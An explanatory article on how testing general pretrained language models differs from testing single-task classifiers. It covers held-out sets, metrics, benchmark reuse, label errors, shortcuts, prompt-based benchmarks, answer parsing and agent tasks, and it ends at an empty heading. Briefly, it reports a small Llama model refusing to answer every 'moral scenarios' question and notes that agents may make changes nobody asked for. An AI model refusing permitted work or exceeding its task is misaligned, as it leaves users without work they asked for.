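# How Testing General Pretrained Language Models Differs from Testing Single-Task Systems

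## How were systems built for one task tested, and why did it work?

Evaluation in machine learning measures how well a trained system performs. For decades, researchers built each system for one task, such as reading handwritten digits or translating French into English. The standard test was to keep some examples out of training and count how many of them the finished system got right. This method works poorly for the language models behind current chatbots and coding agents, because one model handles many tasks, answers in free text, and may have been trained on the test questions. Researchers have had to rework most of the method as a result.

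A *single-task system* is a model trained and used for one defined task with a fixed kind of output. *Training* means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. A *test set* is a separate set of examples for measuring the trained model's performance, and a *metric* is the rule that turns its outputs into a score. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that many groups use to compare their models.

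A *general model* starts with *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. In *post-training*, it then learns to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. After that, a user can set it a new task with only a *prompt*, the text the model receives as input.

Ten years ago, a company that wanted to sort customer messages into billing, delivery, returns and fraud would have had staff label a few thousand old messages, then used them to train a classifier, a model whose only possible outputs are those four labels. Today it might instead send each message to a general model with a prompt that lists the categories and asks for one of them. The general model can fail in three ways that have become central to testing. It may tell a customer about a refund rule that does not exist, which is a *hallucination*,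 a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. It may report 95% confidence in labels of which only 80% are right, which is *overconfidence*. Or it may write the customer an apology when the company wanted a label, which is *off-task output*. The trained classifier can also be overconfident, but it cannot invent a refund rule or write an apology.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77* describes a real dataset of this kind, which contains 13,083 customer queries to an online bank, each with one of 77 labels. For example, the query "I am still waiting on my card?" has the label for card arrival.

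### The held-out method

Suppose the company has 6,000 labelled messages. The engineers shuffle them and set 1,000 aside as a *held-out test set*. They train the classifier on the other 5,000, usually keeping some back as a validation set for comparing settings. After choosing a version, they run it once on the test messages and report the share it labels correctly. They need unseen messages because a model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones. They shuffle so that the test messages come from the same source, in the same mix, as the training messages.

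The company wants to know the error rate on all the messages it might receive, but it can observe the error rate on only 1,000 of them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls the first rate the expected error and the second the empirical error. The empirical error of a model f is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the test items, where x is a message, y is its correct label, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is the average of the same quantity over the whole population from which the messages come. The paper gives three conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train or tune the model on them. The test items must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. There must also be enough test items.

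The number of messages the company needs depends on how precisely it wants to measure the classifier's accuracy. If the true accuracy is p, the score on n independently drawn messages varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. For a score of 90% on 1,000 messages, the estimated standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the company should report 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. It would need four times as many messages to halve that margin.

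A rival classifier that scores 91% on the same 1,000 messages may therefore be no better. A more precise comparison leaves out the messages on which the two agree. If only the rival is right on 30 messages and only the original is right on 20, the rival leads by 10. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of √50, or about 7, so it could easily explain that lead. These calculations account only for chance in which messages were sampled. They assume that the labels are right and that next year's messages will resemble last year's.

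Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the procedure to Bill Highleyman, who set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers. It became the norm in the late 1980s through DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. DARPA had paid for years of work on problems such as machine translation and object recognition without getting the promised solutions, and its staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. They published a concrete problem with training data, kept the evaluation data hidden, and ranked everyone's systems by one metric. A public leaderboard became the usual way to display the ranking.

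### The classic metrics

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest metric, but it is often misleading. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test messages report fraud. A classifier that never gives the label "fraud" can still reach 95% accuracy, even though it misses every fraud message. Two other metrics measure how well a classifier handles the fraud label itself. *Precision* is the share of messages labelled as fraud that are about fraud. *Recall* is the share of fraud messages that the classifier finds. If a classifier labels 40 messages as fraud, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 67%.

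None of these numbers reflects how much harm an error does. A fraud report sent to the returns queue may cost a customer their savings, whereas a returns request sent to the billing queue wastes a few minutes. Ruder makes the same point in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* about systems that rate the tone of reviews. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds systems for handling text and speech.) Accuracy counts mistaking "positive" for "very positive" as one error, the same as mistaking "very negative" for "very positive", even though the first may do no harm and the second does. Word error rate, used in speech recognition, better reflects the consequences of errors. It adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript and divides by the number of words in the correct version, which roughly tracks the work of correcting the transcript.

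Translation and summarisation were harder to test, since a good translation or summary can take many forms. The standard method was to count shared words. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference's wording the summary contains. Tests of question answering used a simpler score, F1, which measures the overlap between the words in the answer and the reference, ignoring their order.

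Word-overlap scores can favor the wrong reply. Suppose the reference is "Your parcel will arrive on Friday". The reply "It should come on Friday" means nearly the same but shares only two words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.36. The reply "Your parcel will not arrive on Friday" means the opposite but scores 0.92.

Researchers knew this and used the scores anyway, because they were cheap and, averaged over thousands of sentences, tended to favour the better system. Ruder cites an argument by the linguist Mark Liberman that crude metrics are adequate for research over decades if they point in the right general direction, while a product needs metrics that fit its requirements. Researchers then kept using the crude metrics out of habit after systems had improved. Ruder reports that 82% of machine translation papers in 2019 and 2020 evaluated with BLEU alone, although researchers had proposed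 108 alternatives over the previous decade, many of which agreed better with human judges.

Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which scores a system on its own defined task, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures its contribution to something larger. For the company, accuracy on 1,000 messages is an intrinsic measure, and the time customers wait for an answer is an extrinsic one. Academic laboratories could seldom run extrinsic tests, so they substituted intrinsic ones, but Poliak notes that the two often fail to correlate.

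### Why public, reused test sets still worked

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". According to the textbook, a score is a fair estimate only if the test data had no influence on the model. But researchers put their test sets on the internet, ran model after model on them and kept whatever raised the score. Hardt notes that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. If the company's engineers tested 200 versions of their classifier on the same test set, all truly 90% accurate and making independent errors, the best would score about 92.5% by luck alone.

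The best evidence on the damage comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. They returned to the original image sources, followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling pictures as closely as they could, and collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a decade's worth of existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the leading model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance could not explain the ImageNet drop.

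Two explanations remained. Years of tuning might have fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set, or the new images might be harder despite the care taken. Recht and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing many models. If tuning were to blame, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came out of more rounds of it, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model at 90% fell to about 79%, while a model at 95% fell only to about 88%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

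The team also found direct evidence for the explanation that the new images were harder. They drew three alternative ImageNet test sets from the same pool of pictures, all correctly labelled, and varied only how readily human workers had recognised each picture as a member of its class. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest, roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet, the model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. As the team acknowledges, the experiment does not rule out the possibility that test-set reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount.

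Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall on a new test set while the ranking of classifiers stays the same. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer rises as skill increases relative to difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy on the test set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A new test set changes μ and σ for every classifier alike, so all the scores change, but their order depends only on s. They present the model only as an illustration, but it shows that stable rankings require the classifiers to differ in a single kind of skill. If some classifiers were better at animals and others at vehicles, a change in the mix of images could reverse their order.

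They mention two possible reasons why heavy reuse of the test set did so little harm, and find little evidence to choose between them. Researchers may have learned only a little from the test set because they built on a new model only when it clearly beat the old one. Or the models may have been too similar for selection to pick out one that scored well by chance. The convolutional networks in the experiment did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10, so the worst case of 200 independent versions is unrealistic.

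A rebuilt ImageNet is still much like the original. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, instead built a dataset of the same size that was as different from ImageNet as possible. It has 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's, with 1,000 pictures in each, chosen by matching web captions to dictionary definitions without human labellers. They took nine model designs from AlexNet onwards and trained each from scratch on the new pictures, with an equal tuning budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar proportion on both datasets. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

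The same pattern holds for text. In the SQuAD benchmark, a system answers questions by selecting a span of words from a Wikipedia passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new Wikipedia test set for SQuAD and ran more than 100 submitted models on it. F1 scores differed from the originals by 1.5 points on average, and the newest models showed no sign of overfitting to the original test set.

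Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. So the company can sensibly start from a design that outperformed others on other people's messages, but the design's published accuracy is a poor forecast of the accuracy the company will get.

The conclusion has limits even for images. *ImageNot* and ImageNet both consist of pictures posted on the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer* (2023) examined six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as detecting melanoma or leaf disease and identifying animals in camera-trap photos. On four of the six, network designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no improvement. The fitted slope was below 0.05, so a gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of less than half a point on the practical task. The nine designs in *ImageNot* also vary widely in quality,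 which makes their order easier to reproduce than the order of models with nearly equal scores at the top of a leaderboard.

In *ImageNot*, every design trained on the same pictures, so a higher score reflected a better design. General models, by contrast, train on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, which may include the test items (*contamination*).

### Known failures

Wrong labels in a test set make its scores less accurate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged items whose label disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers looked at each flagged item (or at a sample of them in the two largest sets). The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with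 it. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the ten sets. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 2.9% for a set of film reviews, about 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. At a rate of 3%, 30 of the company's 1,000 test messages would have the wrong label, and a perfect classifier would score 97%. Those 30 messages are more than the 19 that the company's margin of error allows for. The error rate for customer messages may well be higher than average. Ying and Thomas, in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, found that over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages in that dataset (14%) may have the wrong label.

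Whether label errors change a ranking depends on their kind. Random mistakes lower every model's score by a similar amount. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, with unreliable annotators, the best design for comparing models collects only one label per item, without repeated checks. Systematic mistakes are worse, since a model can learn to reproduce them and score higher for doing so. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models did this more than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but if the share of mislabelled items in ImageNet had been 6% higher, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

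A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, an image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them elsewhere because it relied on the grass. In another, a system detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions.

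A held-out test set cannot reveal such a rule, because the random split puts the same pattern in both the training and test data. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem, training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all predict the answer, so a test set from the same source cannot show which one a model uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. In the company's data, perhaps every returns request came through a web form that adds the line "Order reference". A classifier that relies on that line will score very well until someone redesigns the form.

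Text benchmarks also had shortcuts. SNLI, a large benchmark of sentence pairs, asks whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote each second sentence to fit a given label, and their wording revealed the label. Poliak reports that a model which read only the second sentence scored twice as high as one that always gives the most common label. One remedy is to write test items by hand so that each isolates a single feature of language. Linguists were building such test suites well before deep learning. Poliak argues for using them alongside ordinary test sets, which contain few rare cases because they reflect how often each feature occurs in real text.

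Even a model that doesn't rely on shortcuts may do worse in use because the inputs differ from those in the test set. Besides their new Wikipedia test set, Miller and colleagues built three more for SQuAD by the same procedure from other kinds of text. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the questions had not become much harder for people. The way a test set is built can also cause such a gap. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching captions alone, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute this to the original selection procedure, in which people looked at candidate pictures and so favoured stereotypical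 ones. Similarly, a company will overstate its model's accuracy if it drops ambiguous messages from the test set because staff could not agree on a label.

Researchers had been writing about most of these problems long before language models became general. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, 192 from the main archive of NLP research and 65 from machine learning venues. Two language models tagged each paper, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers checked every tag by hand. They identified 22 recurring concerns and grouped them under data, metrics, hypotheses and reporting. Two papers from 1981 criticize unclear evaluation goals, one from 1989 calls for tests built around what users actually do, and one from 1997 warns against reusing test sets.

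Attention to these concerns has shifted with little relation to whether they had been solved. The share of papers on reproducibility rose from 1.7% before 2022 to 15.0% in 2022–2024, while the share on whether a better score means a more useful system fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. The review found no papers from 2022–2024 on seven of the concerns, including shortcuts in the data and the reliability of statistical tests. Because the review only samples the literature, this is weak evidence that nobody was working on them. Two leading conferences ask authors to fill in checklists. The one from ACL, the main NLP association, addresses 8 of the 22 concerns, and the one from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, addresses 6. Neither covers whether the labels are correct or whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

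## What changed when one model could be adapted to many tasks?

Until about 2018, researchers who wanted a system for a new language task usually trained most of it from scratch on examples of that task. Pretraining gave them a better starting point. They could adapt one copy of a pretrained model to sorting messages and another to answering questions, and get better results on both. They could now also compare the pretrained models themselves, so they began testing each one on many tasks.

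### One copy of the model for each task

The usual way to adapt a model was *fine-tuning*, or training it further on labelled examples of one task. The customer-service company could fine-tune a pretrained model on its 5,000 training messages and test it on the 1,000 it had set aside, as before.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark for such models. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE fixed the tasks, test items and metrics, but entrants could use any model design and any amount of pretraining text. They uploaded their predictions to a website, which averaged the nine task scores into one number. The held-out method changed little, since each task still had its own training set and test set and a fixed kind of output.

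Scores on GLUE rose quickly. BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in late 2018, scored 80.2, and by July 2019 the best entry had reached 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks with the same design. They left out some tasks in which a system writes text, because automatic metrics such as ROUGE did not match human judgments well enough. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in less than 18 months. Neither benchmark separates leading models today. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in the field, although it covers nine tasks in one language.

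### Two early objections

A final score doesn't show how many examples a model needed to reach it. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and an older pretrained model, ELMo, on two large datasets. Both needed about 40,000 examples to approach their best performance, which the researchers found surprisingly many for models with so much pretraining.

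They proposed a score that rewards fast learning. The examples come in a fixed order. Before each one, the model trains on all the earlier examples and then assigns a probability to the correct label of the next. The score, called the online codelength, is

log₂ k − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the second example to the last. Here k is the number of possible labels, yᵢ is the correct label for input xᵢ, and Wᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. With the company's four labels, a blind guess costs log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 90% pays only 0.15 bits. A model that learns early therefore ends with a lower total, even if a slower one eventually catches up in accuracy. To save computing, the researchers retrained only after each block of thousands of examples.

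The two kinds of score can diverge widely. Extra training on other labelled language tasks raised BERT's F1 on SQuAD, the Wikipedia question-answering benchmark, only from 86.5 to 87.1, but it cut the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. Much of that cut comes from the first block of 10,000 examples, where plain BERT's codelength was that of blind guessing. The model with extra training had already learned to answer questions of this kind. The codelength still does not account for how much text a model saw in pretraining.

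Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, objected to that omission. The paper criticises the practice of pretraining a model on any amount of text, fine-tuning it on a task's training set, and testing it on items from the same distribution as that set. By Linzen's estimates, BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and Google's T5, a year later, from about 130 billion. A person meets fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT, although the two differ mainly in scale. A leaderboard with such entries ranks combinations of design, data and computing budget, and a design that learns well from little text has no chance of ranking high.

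Linzen's other objection is that a matching test set cannot expose shortcuts like the one in SNLI. For example, crowd workers asked to contradict a sentence often just insert "not", and models learn to rely on that word. After BERT was fine-tuned on another crowd-written dataset, it did well on the matching test set but was likely to predict that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective".

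The argument about quantity depends on Linzen's goal, which is a model that learns language as people do. Linzen accepts that an engineer who wants the best available model for a product can use the leaderboard as it stands. The argument about matching test sets applies to the engineer too, since customers do not write like crowd workers. Linzen recommended a standard pretraining text of moderate size, test items written by experts, and benchmarks on which nobody may fine-tune. Researchers soon stopped fine-tuning for many of their tests, but pretraining collections kept growing.

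### A prompt in place of training

OpenAI's GPT-3 made it practical to test without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran the same model on more than two dozen datasets and varied only the text they gave it. In the *zero-shot* setting, the prompt contains an instruction and the test item. In the *one-shot* setting it also contains one worked example, and in the *few-shot* setting it typically contains 10 to 100. These examples do not change the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning usually takes thousands of examples and produces a separate model for each task.

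Worked examples partly serve to show a model what kind of answer the tester wants. In LAMBADA, a model reads a passage and must supply the last word of its final sentence. Nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must end there, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt. Accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 76.2% zero-shot and 68.0% for the best earlier system.

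On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, above fine-tuned systems. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, it scored 29.9% few-shot, while a fine-tuned T5 scored 36.6%. The few-shot comparisons are between a model that saw a few dozen examples and models that trained on thousands. Prompting still involved some tuning. When separate development data were available, Brown and colleagues used them to try several numbers of examples and kept the best.

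### Exams and broad suites

Once a model could attempt a task without a training set, test designers no longer had to supply one. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced an exam, usually called MMLU, to measure what models had learned in pretraining. Its 15,908 four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice tests. Each subject comes with five fixed worked examples to include in the prompt. The researchers chose multiple choice because there is no standard metric for scoring free-text answers.

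GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and its three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. GPT-3's results ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, but some subjects have only 100 test questions, so their scores could be off by up to ten points either way. Leading models have since passed the expert estimate, so MMLU is of little use for comparing them.

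BIG-bench (2022) is broader still, with 204 tasks from 450 authors, including logic puzzles, biology problems and tests of social bias. *Multimodal Deep Learning* explains that the organisers let anyone submit a task and intended the tasks mainly for models without fine-tuning. They hoped that a steady supply of new tasks would end the cycle in which models solve a benchmark and researchers replace it. Scores range from 0 (poor) to 100 (very good). *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models averaged under 20 in 2022, while experts should come close to 100.

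Benchmarks still had to be replaced as models improved. Researchers selected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. They also required more than 100 examples and simple scoring, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Because they chose tasks that the models of the day failed, the set was bound to become outdated quickly. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the latest models scored above 90% by early 2025, and developers had stopped reporting results on it. That paper replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, and researchers were still using the new set in September 2026, for instance in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026).

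Although many tests were available, models were often tested on different ones. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of their 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions about clinical notes in English. The original papers for two prominent models had no test datasets in common. The team raised the average to 96% by running 30 models on their own suite, HELM, with the same prompts, each containing five worked examples. They mapped the possible scenarios before choosing which to include, so that readers could see what was missing.

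HELM also scores each scenario on up to seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A model that does well on accuracy can do much worse on another metric. One model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6% on questions about books and film scripts, the third-best result, but only 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the inputs, such as adding typos, and counted the worst outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that giving every model the same prompt is not necessarily fair, since a prompt may suit some models better than others. The full suite is also expensive to run. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used HELM-lite, a version with ten scenarios that still includes MMLU.

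### Measuring the model or its adapted versions

GLUE, MMLU and HELM all measure a pretrained model through adapted versions of it, whether fine-tuned or prompted. Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call this extrinsic evaluation. Measuring the pretrained model's own properties is, in their terms, intrinsic evaluation. (Poliak uses the same two words for a different distinction.)

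They considered scores from adapted versions necessary but insufficient. Suppose the company fine-tunes one model on 5,000 messages, gives another a prompt with five examples, and finds the fine-tuned one more accurate. The difference may come from the models themselves or only from how they were adapted. For the same reason, a developer who changes the pretraining data cannot easily tell from a suite's results whether the change helped. An average over many tasks is also a weak basis for predicting behaviour on a new task, and it may mislead policymakers who take it at face value. Finally, a suite can only measure abilities that somebody thought of testing. For example, researchers discovered that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt by working with the model directly.

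The most common direct measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts held-out text. GPT-3's perplexity on an old collection of English text was 20.5, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 or 21 equally likely words. Perplexity can be measured without a task, but it cannot compare models with incompatible training objectives, and it is useful only if it correlates with something people care about. Among GPT-3's sizes, lower perplexity went with better task scores. But across the model families in HELM, perplexity on The Pile, a large text collection, was a poor predictor of task accuracy, although some of those models had trained on The Pile and others had not.

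Another direct measure, borrowed from the study of human language, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Bommasani and colleagues concede that even this test may be a kind of task, so the two kinds of measurement are not sharply distinct. They advise reporting everything that went into an adaptation, including any examples used to choose the prompt. They also expected benchmarks to include a greater variety of tasks, with fewer examples for each. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) anticipated the same shift.

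### Three ways of reading an answer

Even a multiple-choice test needs a rule that turns the model's output into a choice, a part of the adaptation that is easy to overlook. Liang and colleagues reproduce an MMLU anatomy question about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis, and D is correct. The model outputs below are invented to show how each rule works.

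Engineers can add a small output layer to the model and fine-tune it on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The layer turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single score. They run the model once for each option, with the option attached to the question, and might get scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 3.1 for options A to D. To convert these into probabilities, they raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives 11%, 7%, 5% and 77%. The system picks D, the most probable option. Its answer may be wrong, but it is always one of the four options.

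A general model needs no extra layer, because it already gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each GPT-3 prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose these are 5%, 3%, 8% and 24%, with most of the remaining 60% on "The". The software records D as the answer, even though the model would probably have started a sentence with "The" if it had been generating text freely.

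Brown and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the options' full wording. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. Suppose "tolerance" is one token with probability 0.3, and the correct answer, "homeostasis", is three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The product for "homeostasis" is 0.17, so "tolerance" scores higher. Averaging per token, by taking the cube root of 0.17, raises the score for "homeostasis" to 0.55, above that of "tolerance". For three datasets, they divided each option's probability by the probability of the same words after only "Answer:", which offsets the advantage of common words.

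Prompt details can greatly change a model's score. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a text, when Liang and colleagues presented each ending in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed all the endings in one prompt. The second version also included five worked examples, so the layout may not account for the whole difference.

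In the remaining method, the model writes its answer and software parses the text. The model might write "Sure! The term is homeostasis, so the answer is (D)." A rule that looks for a letter after "answer is" correctly records D. But if the model writes "A stable internal state is called homeostasis", a rule that takes the first standalone capital letter wrongly records A, which is anabolism. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that simple text matching identified the model's choice in 55% of replies to survey questions, while a small language model fine-tuned for the purpose did so in 99%. The model may also refuse to answer or name something that is not on the list, and the tester has to decide how to score such replies.

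Developers tend to compare probabilities during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions in a set format. After post-training, they usually score written answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A benchmark's method matters because the two methods can record different choices.

The answer a model writes often differs from the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave MMLU questions to six post-trained open models, told them to reply with a single letter, and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer each model wrote. The two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and on 51.4% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. That Llama model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its probabilities. It also refused, in writing, to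 answer any question in the subject "moral scenarios", which comparing the probabilities of four letters would not reveal. An early Mistral model scored almost the same by the two methods, 52.0% and 51.2%, but they recorded different choices on 15.1% of the questions.

The method used to read a model's answers can change its ranking. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested four models on MMLU. Google's Gemma came last, with 30.2%, when scored by first-token probability, but second, with 50.8%, when scored by its written answers, ahead of two versions of Llama 2. Gemma often began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was usually not an answer letter. Earlier image classifiers, whose rankings were stable, all gave their answers in the same form.

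These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the mismatch had fallen to 13.2% in the largest Llama 2 model, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. For a chatbot, it is still better to score the written answer, because that is what users see. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, so their first token does not indicate their choice.

### Tasks carried out by agents

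Some tests now check the results of a model's actions instead of a written answer. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, then software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A coding benchmark may give the agent a real bug report and a copy of the program, then run the program's own tests on the edited code. The company could give its model a copy of the order system and a customer's complaint, then check whether the right refund appears in the database.

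In agent tasks, testers fix the starting state, the tools and the limits on time or cost, then score the final state. That score does not show where an agent went wrong, and an agent that passes may have made changes nobody asked for. By 2026, agent tasks had become a main way of comparing leading models, because those models scored near the maximum on most of the older exams.

The table sets a typical test of a single-task system beside one of a general model.

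| | Single-task system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled examples of the task, usually from the same source as the test set | A very large, often undisclosed text collection that may include the test items, followed by post-training |
| Output | One of a fixed set of labels, or another fixed form | Free text, or actions through tools |
| Unit scored | One prediction per test item, from the trained system alone | An answer or a finished task, from the model together with its prompt, tools and answer-reading rule |
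| Source of randomness | Choice of test items; random starting values and order of examples in training | Choice of test items; wording of the prompt, choice of worked examples, and random selection of tokens as the model writes |
| Typical failures | Shortcuts, and lower accuracy on inputs from a new source | Hallucination, overconfidence and off-task output, as well as shortcuts |

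## How much does a score depend on the wording of the prompt and on repeated runs?

The company's trained classifier takes a customer's message as its only input. It scores each of the four labels and outputs the one with the highest score. The same message normally gets the same label every time, so the engineers need to run each test message only once.

A general model also needs a prompt, and there are many ways to write one. One engineer might ask which category fits the message, while another might list the categories as options A to D and add five worked examples. Changing the wording, layout or order of examples changes the model's input, which may change its answer. Settings, such as how long the model is allowed to reason before it answers, can also affect the result.

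Chance adds further variation, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws an unlikely token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that answers can still vary. Computers round their intermediate results, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the load on the server. A tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Users often can't set the temperature for models that reason before answering.

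### Early measurements and a reply

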